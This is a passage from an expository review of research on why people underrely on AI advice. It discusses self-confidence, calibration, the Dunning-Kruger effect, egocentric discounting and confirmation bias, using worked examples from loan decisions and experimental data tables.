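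Participants requested the AI's advice for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. The two effects were nearly equal and opposite, as they should be if people subtract self-confidence from trust. Participants with more self-confidence also copied less of the advice they received. But a plan for a camping trip has no single right answer, so the experiment can't show whether they were wrong to copy less.

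Turning down advice may also make people more confident. Colombatto and colleagues found that self-confidence rose more among participants who declined the advice than among those who requested it. ChatGPT scored the plans against a model answer, and plans written without advice contained 27% of its steps, compared with 55% for plans written with advice. However, the researchers had deleted one important step from the advice for each event, and participants who declined the advice were about twice as likely to include that step (30% against 15%).

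Self-confidence and beliefs about the AI can also affect each other, which makes them harder to separate. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. If a bank told the officer that its AI was 95% sure, she might think better of the AI, which should make her more willing to switch. But she might also feel surer of herself, which should make her less willing. Researchers therefore need to measure her self-confidence again after she sees the AI's confidence.

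### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

High self-confidence is harmless when it is accurate. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore looked at whether people's confidence matched the correctness of their first answers. They distinguish four combinations, each of which leads to a different expectation when the AI disagrees:

| Confidence | First answer | Match | Expected response to the AI |
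|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | Matched | Holds firm, correctly |
| High | Wrong | Overconfident | Rejects good advice |
| Low | Right | Underconfident | Accepts bad advice |
| Low | Wrong | Matched | Switches, correctly |

These labels depend on how each case turned out. A person who is 90% sure of each answer and right nine times out of ten is calibrated, but she counts as overconfident on the one she gets wrong.

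In the first of three studies, 94 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 20 profiles, they gave a first answer, rated their confidence in it from 50% to 100%, and then saw the AI's prediction. The AI was right about 15 of the 20. When people disagreed with it, they more often ended up wrong if they had been confident in a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one.

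Ma and colleagues also calculated each participant's calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone is 60% sure of each of ten answers and gets eight right, and is 90% sure of each of another ten and gets seven right. Both gaps are 20 points, so her calibration error is 20 points, even though her average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

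Calibration error correlated with underreliance at 0.40 and with overreliance at 0.34. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the correlation with underreliance doesn't show that overconfidence caused it. Ma and colleagues then tested ways of correcting people's confidence, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

The correlations may also reflect skill. Ma and colleagues used the simpler rates of underreliance and overreliance, which don't account for first answers. Suppose two participants always feel 80% sure and switch in half of their disagreements with the AI, whether or not the advice is good. One is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

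| Accuracy of first answers | Calibration error | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 points | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 20 points | 20% | 70% |

The less accurate participant has a higher calibration error and higher rates of both kinds of error, yet both participants respond to disagreement in the same way. Both would have an RAIR and an RSR of 0.5. The correlations that Ma and colleagues found could therefore arise even if confidence had no effect on switching.

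The study also tested the effect of showing people the AI's confidence in each prediction, which 50 participants saw and 44 did not. Those who saw it underrelied more and overrelied less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that the figures made people notice the AI's uncertainty. On half of the profiles, its confidence averaged only 60%, and it was right about six of those ten. A participant who felt 75% sure of her own answer would easily dismiss such advice, but if she was right only 55% of the time on those profiles, she would have done better to follow it.

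This result is also evidence that people compare themselves with the AI. Seeing the AI's confidence changed how much they relied on it but did not significantly change how well calibrated they were. If they had judged only themselves, information about the AI should have made little difference.

### Poor self-knowledge and delegation

Fügener and colleagues studied the same problem in delegation, where people can't learn from a disagreement with the AI that they may be wrong. Participants sorted 100 photographs into ten categories. Some could hand any photograph to an AI they knew was right about 77% of the time. They earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was their own or the AI's.

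People working alone got 71.7% right, and people who could delegate to the AI got 74.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI had done the delegating, passing a photograph to a person whenever its own estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the pairs would have got 87.0% right by the study's calculation. That is close to the 89.9% they could have reached by always choosing whoever was right. People and the AI had different strengths, but people made little use of that difference when they delegated.

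In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group received advice to keep only the photographs they rated 4, and for a third group the software applied this rule automatically.

| Condition | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

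Delegation more than doubled, but accuracy rose by less than three points, to about what the AI achieved alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to poor self-knowledge. People felt surer about the photographs that more people got right among the 59 easier ones, but their certainty was unrelated to difficulty among the 41 harder ones. They delegated the photographs that felt hard to them, but among the harder ones that feeling didn't predict which they would get wrong.

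People were, however, right more often when they were more certain. In the free-choice group, they were right on 43% of the photographs they kept when they rated their certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. They could have delegated more of the photographs they were less sure about. They knew that the AI was right 77% of the time overall, but they kept many photographs on which they did much worse. The AI may also have done worse on those photographs, so the gain from delegating them is uncertain.

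People delegated far more once they knew the rule, so Fügener and colleagues conclude that they were not reluctant to use the AI. Some of the study's results, however, suggest a little reluctance. When the software enforced the rule, people reported higher certainty on the easier photographs, possibly to keep the software from taking those photographs away from them.

The researchers later tested whether feedback would help, in an experiment with 289 people. Half of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. This group delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 12.0% in the group without feedback, and their certainty still didn't track difficulty on the harder ones. The typical participant in both groups delegated one photograph in 100. Average accuracy was about 54%, which Fügener and colleagues link to a wider decline in the quality of online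 participants' work during the pandemic. The average participant would have gained about 23 percentage points in accuracy by delegating every photograph.

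## People who overestimate their own skill

The least accurate people have the most to gain from good advice. If an AI judges 80% of loan applicants correctly, an officer who judges 60% correctly would get 20 more right in every 100 by always following it, while an officer who judges 78% correctly would get only two more. Underreliance would therefore do the most harm if the least accurate people also overrated themselves the most, and a well-known finding in psychology suggests that they do.

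### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people with the least skill at a task overestimate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning first described it in 1999. In their test of logical reasoning, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants outscored only about 12% of the group, but on average they thought they had outscored 68%. The highest-scoring quarter underestimated their standing, though by less.

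Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same skills to judge their work as to do it well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice the mistake on rereading. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, call this the dual-burden account, because unskilled people both perform badly and lack the insight to realise it. Skilled people may underrate themselves because they assume that other people know what they know, according to *Why we think we know more than we do*, a University of Michigan interview with Dunning.

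If the dual-burden account is correct, weak performers may also struggle to recognise good advice. A loan officer who doesn't know that irregular income predicts default will misjudge some self-employed applicants, and when the AI disagrees with her, she won't see why it might be right.

### The statistical objection

Luck can produce the same pattern even if everyone judges themselves equally well. Suppose all the officers in a bank are equally skilled. Each gets 12 of 20 applicants right on average, and each guesses that she got 13. By chance, some get only 9 right and others get 15. The low scorers have overestimated themselves by four and the high scorers have underestimated themselves by two. If they all assessed another 20 applicants, both groups would average 12 right and overestimate by one.

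People with extreme scores usually owe them partly to luck, so their next scores tend to be closer to average. This is called regression to the mean. Researchers can guard against it by ranking people's skill on one set of questions, then comparing people's estimates of their own performance with their scores on another set.

Even then, weak performers may overestimate themselves most without having less insight into their skill than others do. People generally have only a rough idea of how they rank and tend to think they are above average. If every officer believes she is better than 65% of her colleagues, an officer who is better than only 10% overestimates herself by 55 percentage points, and one who is better than 90% underestimates herself by 25. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that errors can go in only one direction at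 either end of the scoring scale, so someone who gets every question wrong can overestimate her score but can't underestimate it.

Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect reply that regression to the mean can't explain all the evidence. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of the original 1999 experiments and later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues. Kruger and Dunning also found that people overestimated themselves less after training in the task, as the dual-burden account predicts.

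McIntosh and colleagues tested both sides' claims with 151 current and former university students. Participants solved puzzles by choosing which of two shapes completed a grid. The researchers used 48 puzzles to measure skill and another 90 for the other measurements. After each of the 90, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their total score and rank.

Less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more. Skill correlated at −0.43 with how much people overestimated their score and −0.57 with how much they overestimated their rank, so regression to the mean did not fully explain the pattern. But the results also gave little support to the dual-burden account. Weak performers were less confident about individual puzzles than strong performers. Both groups were about equally unsure when they were wrong, but strong performers were much surer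 when they were right. Weak performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but no worse than their limited grasp of the puzzles would predict. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the pattern came from differences in people's scores, and that differences in insight, if anything, slightly weakened it.

These results make it less obvious that weak performers will reject the most advice. People usually accept or reject advice one case at a time, so an officer who feels unsure about each applicant may take advice readily even if she would overestimate how many of the whole batch she judged correctly. And if everyone has a similar opinion of themselves, the weakest officer is no more likely to reject advice than the strongest, although rejecting it does her more harm.

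Which explanation is right also affects the remedy. If weak performers can't judge their own performance because they lack skill, a bank would have to teach them to assess loans better. If they just guess too high, showing them their scores might be enough.

### Logic questions with an AI adviser

He and colleagues tested whether people who overestimate themselves rely less on AI. Their online experiment had 249 participants, after they excluded 65 who failed attention checks. Participants answered logic questions with four options each and earned a small bonus for every correct final answer. In one question, a physician notes that doctors in one country prescribe far less ulcer medicine than doctors in two similar countries, and concludes that people there get fewer ulcers. Participants had to find the fact that would most strengthen this argument. (The correct answer is that people with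 ulcers are just as likely to get a prescription there as in one of the other countries.)

Participants answered a batch of six questions, then four more, then a second batch of six. They answered each question before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was right on four questions in each batch of six.

The experiment varied explanations and a tutorial independently. About half of the participants saw explanations with the advice, which highlighted the five phrases that most influenced the model. About half received the tutorial during the middle four questions. It showed them the correct answer to each question and, if their final answer was wrong, explained why the correct option was right and theirs was not. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

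After each batch of six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers sorted participants by whether their estimate for the first batch was too low, accurate or too high. The table shows each group's averages for that batch. RAIR is the share of useful corrections from the AI that people accepted, and RSR is the share of right first answers that they kept when the AI was wrong.

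| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The 101 people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer much less often than those who judged their score accurately, and they accepted useful corrections less than half as often. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI. From these results, He and colleagues concluded that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance.

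The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance, overall or among people who overestimated themselves. Most participants who saw the highlights rated them only slightly or very slightly helpful. He and colleagues suggest that the highlights were hard to use because participants still had to work out how the phrases fitted together.

### How rejecting advice can make someone an overestimator

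The difference between the groups is large, but overconfidence may not have caused it. He and colleagues compared people's estimates with the scores they got after seeing the advice. Anyone who rejected good advice got a lower score, which made their estimate more likely to be too high.

Suppose three participants each get three of the six questions right at first. The AI could correct two of each participant's three wrong answers. All three participants keep the answers they got right and estimate that they ended up with four right.

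| | Right at first | Useful corrections accepted | Right in the end | Estimate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 3 | 2 of 2 | 5 | 4 | Underestimated |
| Petra | 3 | 1 of 2 | 4 | 4 | Accurate |
| Omar | 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 | 4 | Overestimated |

They are equally skilled and have the same opinion of their results, but Omar counts as an overestimator because he rejected the advice. He might have rejected it because he was tired or distrusted computers.

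People who overestimated their scores got about 2.7 questions right, while people who judged themselves accurately got about 3.7. In the tutorial group, participants whose first estimate was wrong, in either direction, were off by an average of 1.67 questions. If that average also holds for everyone who overestimated, they thought they had about 4.4 right. Their estimates would then be about 0.7 questions higher than the accurate group's, while their scores were one question lower. Lower scores would therefore account for more than half of the difference in overestimation between the groups, and rejecting good advice could contribute to this because it directly lowers scores.

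The RSR figures also fit this alternative better than they fit overconfidence. Overconfident people should keep their answers whether they are right or wrong, which would give them a low RAIR and a high RSR. The people who overestimated their skill had the lowest averages on both measures, and those who underestimated it had the highest, though the overestimators' RSR was not significantly lower than the accurate group's. Sorting people by their final scores would tend to produce this result, because accepting bad advice lowers a score just as rejecting good advice does.

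He and colleagues also compared the 63 lowest-scoring participants with the 63 highest-scoring. The low scorers were more likely to have overestimated themselves (73% vs. 11%) and had a lower RAIR (0.21 vs. 0.64). This comparison has the same problem, because it also sorts people by their scores after advice. With only six questions, bad luck would also make many low scorers look overconfident.

The estimates are also an imperfect measure of self-confidence because participants estimated how many questions they got right with the AI's help. Someone could overestimate her score because she thought too highly of the AI.

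### What happened after the tutorial

Of the participants who received the tutorial, 50 had overestimated their first score and 37 had underestimated it. He and colleagues compared these participants' results before and after the tutorial.

| | Overestimated: before | Overestimated: after | Underestimated: before | Underestimated: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
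| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

People who had overestimated themselves improved somewhat, but none of the changes passed the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. Those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse on accuracy, RAIR and RSR. Across both groups, the average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

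He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made some underestimators overconfident by showing them that they were better than they had thought. It may also have lowered their trust in the AI, whose advice was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions. Either change should have made them switch to the AI's advice less often, but their switch fraction barely changed, and they became worse at choosing when to switch.

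Regression to the mean could explain much of this. People who underestimated their first score had often been lucky, and their accuracy then fell to about the experiment's overall average of 57%. Luck probably played a large part in the scores. Participants' accuracy over the two batches had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and luck alone would have produced one of about 14 points if everyone had had a 57% chance of getting each question right. Errors in people's estimates should also shrink even without a tutorial, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

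The fall in RSR is harder to explain this way. The underestimators ended at 0.30, while participants overall had averaged about 0.4 in the first batch. The tutorial may have done some harm here, but this result comes from 37 people with at most two relevant questions each.

He and colleagues also report that, among overestimators, improvements in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy. They define self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so it improves automatically when an overestimator's accuracy rises. Someone who estimates a score of four both times but goes from two correct answers to four improves on both measures without changing her opinion of herself.

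### An experiment that could settle the question

A comparison with people who had no tutorial would show how much of the change was regression to the mean. Of the 125 such people in the experiment, 51 had overestimated their first score. They also answered a second batch and estimated their results, but the published analysis doesn't compare them with the overestimators who had the tutorial. It compares people with and without the tutorial only across all participants in the second batch, and it found no significant effect on any measure. He and colleagues suggest that benefits for one group cancelled out harm to another. They published their data, so other researchers could check this.

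Even that comparison wouldn't show whether overconfidence causes underreliance, because the tutorial corrected people's opinions of their own skill, taught them some logic, and showed them some of the AI's mistakes all at once.

In a better experiment, people would first answer a set of questions without the AI and estimate how many they got right. Researchers could then measure how much people rely on the AI for a second set of questions, comparing people who are equally accurate but estimate their scores differently. To test for cause and effect, they could tell a random half of the participants their real scores on the first set. If overconfidence causes underreliance, people who overestimated their scores and were then told the real ones should accept more good advice than similar people who weren't told. The second set would need many questions on which participants disagree with the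 AI, including plenty where the AI is wrong, to show whether the feedback also made people accept bad advice.

### Familiarity with a game

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, avoided some of these problems by asking participants about their knowledge before giving them any advice. The 529 participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill, each ordering either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. Lobster earned a player more points in any single round, but the other two diners, which were simulated, tended to copy the player's previous order. The best long-run choice depended on how often the simulated diners retaliated and forgave.

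An AI adviser called the Dining Guru estimated this from the earlier rounds and recommended a dish when players moved the mouse over it. Some players got a version with errors. On average, players made the best choice 59% of the time, about as often as the version with the most errors (60%) and less often than the error-free Guru (78%).

Before the game, participants rated how familiar they were with similar games. After some training, they took an 11-question test of how well they understood the game. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test. They also reported more trust in the Guru but followed its advice less often. For each standard deviation increase in reported familiarity, trust was 0.24 standard deviations higher and the rate of following advice was 0.29 standard deviations lower.

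Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players thought the Guru was good but believed they were better. If so, the players rejected its advice without distrusting it. Schaffer and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that participants exaggerated their trust out of politeness. Some people may also tend to agree with any questionnaire statement, which would raise both their reported familiarity and their reported trust.

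The study provides only indirect evidence of underreliance. Players counted as following the advice if they looked at a recommendation and ordered that dish, even if they would have ordered it anyway, and those who claimed more familiarity looked less often. The measure also doesn't separate good advice from bad. Claiming to know a game is different from overestimating one's score, although the low test results suggest that many of these players knew less than they thought.

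Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of the points that the Guru expected from each dish. Among the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity, the chart raised the share of rounds in which they followed the advice from about 30% to 40%. It had no significant effect on how often the other players followed the advice. Among the quarter who claimed the most familiarity, players who saw the chart were worse at describing what was happening in the game, which Schaffer and colleagues attribute to information overload. If these results hold more widely, explanations may be least helpful to people who greatly overestimate their own skill.

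### When people use ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge the work they do with AI. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question, but they chose the final answer themselves. On average, they got 13.0 questions right and thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.5 right.

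The researchers report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. This conclusion comes from a statistical model that separates two influences on self-estimates. One is bias, a general tendency to guess too high. The other is noise, which reflects how little people know about their own skill and pulls the estimates of weak and strong performers closer together. The model gives a person's estimate as

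expected share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

where θ is her skill, b is bias, σ is noise and Φ converts the result into a probability. If σ is 1, there is no such pull, and the researchers count a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. They estimated b at 0.23 and σ at 1.78 without AI, and 0.45 and 1.01 with it. The table applies these figures to a weaker and a stronger performer.

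| | Real share correct | Expected without AI | Expected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker performer (θ = −0.5) | 31% | 44% | 48% |
| Stronger performer (θ = 0.8) | 79% | 72% | 89% |

Without AI, the weaker performer overestimates herself and the stronger one underestimates herself. With AI, both overestimate.

The familiar pattern still appeared in the raw scores, where the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues note that a general bias alone could produce this difference. They also acknowledge that AI may have made people similarly skilled without making them more aware of how well they were doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) likewise interprets the result as a sign that people's opinions of their performance no longer match their competence.

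In a second experiment, 452 people could earn extra money for accurate estimates. Those with AI got 13.3 questions right and overestimated their scores by 3.8, while those without it got 9.7 right and overestimated by 3.9. AI therefore improved people's results without increasing their overestimation. The model's noise estimate was again clearly above 1 only in the group without AI.

Participants in the first experiment also estimated how well they and ChatGPT would each have done alone.

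| | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participant alone | 11.6 | 9.5 (earlier sample) |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

Participants overrated ChatGPT by about four questions and themselves by about two. 59% of them said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. People can therefore greatly overestimate their results while relying too much on an AI, so a high estimate of one's score with AI doesn't reliably indicate underreliance.

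## Discounting advice and defending a first choice

People can cling to an answer without overrating their skill in general. A loan officer who knows she is average at judging loans may still favour her view of an applicant because it is hers, or because she has already written it down. Psychologists have described several such biases, mostly from experiments in which people advised each other.

### Egocentric discounting

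Egocentric discounting means giving another's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, relative to one's own opinion. Researchers usually study it with numerical estimates, because people can then accept part of the advice. They calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer values a house at £200,000 and the AI values it at £300,000. She then settles on £230,000. She has moved £30,000 of the £100,000 gap towards the AI's valuation, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

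A weight of 0.3 isn't always too low. If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the size of her typical error and a is the size of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half as large as hers, it is 0.8. Her 0.3 would be right only if the AI's typical error were about one and a half times hers. *Context of advice* makes the related point that even equal weighting counts as discounting when the adviser is an expert.

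Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found in three studies that people discounted both good and poor advice relative to their own opinion, though they gave good advice more weight. A fourth study measured how much people would pay for advice. People quickly formed a view of how good an adviser was, and the results suggested that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

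Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate, picked at random, and gave a final one, earning a bonus each time it was more accurate than average. The average weight of advice was 0.27, although the advisers' estimates were off by an average of 50 years, compared with 56 for the participants'. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

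The advice still cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another 3% to 5%. The formula for the best weight helps explain why the further gain is so small. When two people are equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 cuts the typical error by 29%, and a weight of 0.27 cuts it by 22%. But if the adviser's typical error is half the other person's, the best weight cuts the error by 55% and a weight of 0.27 cuts it by only 26%. Discounting therefore adds much more error when the adviser is a good AI than when the adviser is an equal.

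An average weight can also hide very different responses. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower and 22% were 0.7 or higher, so most people didn't consistently move a quarter of the way toward the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people first decide whether to heed advice and then how far to move. Among its participants, who numbered at least 1,100, beliefs about how well people and AI perform a task affected whether they heeded the advice. Those who did heed it used it similarly whether it came from people or AI.

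Discounting is one of the better-established findings about advice. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

### Why people discount advice

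Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's. The officer remembers the damp cellar and the busy road that led her to £200,000, but the AI gives her only a number. People who know more about a subject can recall more reasons, so if he is right, they should discount advice more. The more accurate half of the students did, giving advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. However, accurate people also have good grounds for giving advice less weight, so this result fits other explanations too.

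If people discount advice mainly because they can't see the reasons behind it, as Yaniv suggests, showing them the reasons should help. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, tested this with 118 students, who answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after advice from a GPT model. Neither a written justification nor the correctness of the advice significantly changed how much weight the students gave it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found that advice on moral questions influenced people even without reasons. These results count against Yaniv's explanation, but not decisively, because people may be less persuaded by reasons they read than by reasons they thought of themselves.

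Anchoring is another possible cause. An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it, even if it is arbitrary. The officer may start from £200,000 and adjust too little, as she might if a colleague had supplied the figure. De Brito Duarte and Campos argue in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that the estimates people make before they receive an AI's advice can act as anchors.

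Both explanations predict less discounting when people have no opinion of their own. Yaniv et al. (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods from other people's estimates. Participants who could not form their own estimate first were more accurate than those who could, because they weighed the other estimates without favouring one of their own. The experiment removed their own reasons and their anchor at the same time, so it can't show which of the two causes discounting.

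People without an opinion may instead accept too much advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult one. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Most participants probably knew little about these details, so their ignorance may explain the effect as much as the lack of a first answer does.

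A third possibility is that people discount advice because they think they are better than their advisers. Giving advice a weight of 0.27 would be right for someone who believed that the adviser's typical error was 64% larger than their own. Yaniv doubts this explanation because people took account of the quality of the advice and of how much they themselves knew, but they could do both and still consistently overrate themselves.

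More recent experiments suggest that misjudging one's overall ability can't fully explain underreliance. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes work by Zonca and colleagues in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant and some less, and the reliability of their stated confidence also varied. People gave their own judgment too much weight even when the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible performance with the best advisers. The researchers suggest that people accept that an adviser knows more on average but too often treat the current case as an exception. If so, a bank that shows the officer her accuracy and the AI's will correct only part of her underreliance.

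Discounting may also be a sensible habit that people bring into the laboratory. According to *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants would earn more if they took more advice, but in everyday life too much trust can lead to large losses. Some advisers are careless or have something to sell. This could explain the habit, but an officer would still do worse by applying it to an AI that her bank has tested.

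### Advice from people and advice from algorithms

If people discount all advice, giving little weight to an AI's advice doesn't show that they dislike AI. Researchers have to compare it with the weight people give to the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did this in a series of experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

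| Task | Weight when the source was "an algorithm" | Weight when the source was "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, but participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight.

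The preference weakened when people compared the algorithm with themselves. In another experiment, 403 people could earn a bonus for accurately estimating a US state's rank by number of airline passengers. Before estimating, they chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

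These participants chose before they had made an estimate or seen any facts about the state. They had no first answer to defend and no private reasons behind one, so neither anchoring nor Yaniv's explanation can account for the drop from 88% to 66%. A belief in one's own superiority could explain it, because people were more confident in their own estimate (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53). They were even more confident in the algorithm (about 3.7 in both groups), which explains why most of them chose it anyway.

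Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their work. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by a certain date. The lay people gave the algorithm more weight than human advisers, while the professionals heavily discounted both. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the lay people made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. The accuracy result depends on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened. But the professionals discounted human advice as well, which suggests that they were attached to their own judgment rather than showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms in particular.

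People can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still underrely on them more. Logg and colleagues told 671 people that advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used estimates from 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, about half of the 0.5 it deserved. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, but an average of 314 estimates deserves a weight close to 1, so the shortfall was more than twice as large (0.66 against 0.26). A bank would miss this underreliance if it only compared how its staff treat AI advice and human advice.

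### Recent results with AI

Newer experiments also find that people discount AI advice, though not always less than human advice. In *Seeing Things Differently* (2025), Kumar, Tham and Steyvers had 275 people estimate how many objects a jar held, then showed them the estimate of an adviser who had looked at the jar from another angle. All the advice came from people, but 75 participants believed it came from an AI. Both groups favoured their own estimates, but the group that believed the adviser was an AI did so less. Participants also gave advice more weight when the adviser had the better view.

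*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found no such advantage for AI. People who revised a forecast gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. The word "expert" may explain the difference from Logg and colleagues' results, since their human advisers were mostly ordinary participants. The figure for the personal AI rose to 0.55 when the researchers fitted one weight to all the forecasts instead of averaging individual weights.

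Some participants saw forecasts from both the personal AI and a company's AI. They gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35, the company's AI 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28. If all three forecasts were equally accurate and their errors independent, the best weights would be a third each, so participants would have discounted the AIs' advice very little. The same weights would show substantial discounting if the AIs were much more accurate than the participants. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight relative to their own opinions, and notes that this matches earlier research on human advice.

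People who think well of an AI adviser may not act on its recommendations. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This is another case in which attitudes and behaviour did not match, though it isn't evidence of underreliance, because a donation has no correct amount.

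### Confirmation bias after a choice

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give more credit to, evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength* (2020), Kappes, Harvey and colleagues studied how it affects people who have just made a choice. Participants judged whether a house's price was above or below a given figure and bet on their answer. After seeing a partner's answer and the size of the partner's bet, they could change their own bet. When the partner agreed, a large bet raised participants' confidence more than a small one, but the size of the bet made little difference when the partner disagreed.

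The same bias would be costly for a loan officer whose AI displays its confidence. Say she is 70% sure that an applicant will repay, and the AI predicts default. If both sets of probabilities are accurate and their errors are independent, she should respond very differently to a hesitant AI and a confident one:

| The AI's confidence in default | Her odds of repayment after the advice | Probability of repayment | What she should do |
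|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.56 | 61% | Keep her answer |
| 95% | (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12 | 11% | Switch |

An officer with the bias that Kappes and colleagues found would keep her answer whether the AI disagreed with high or low confidence. She would therefore reject the AI's most confident advice, which she has the most to gain from. Egocentric discounting would make people adjust too little to advice in general, whereas this bias would make them respond to the AI's confidence when it agrees with them and hardly at all when it disagrees.

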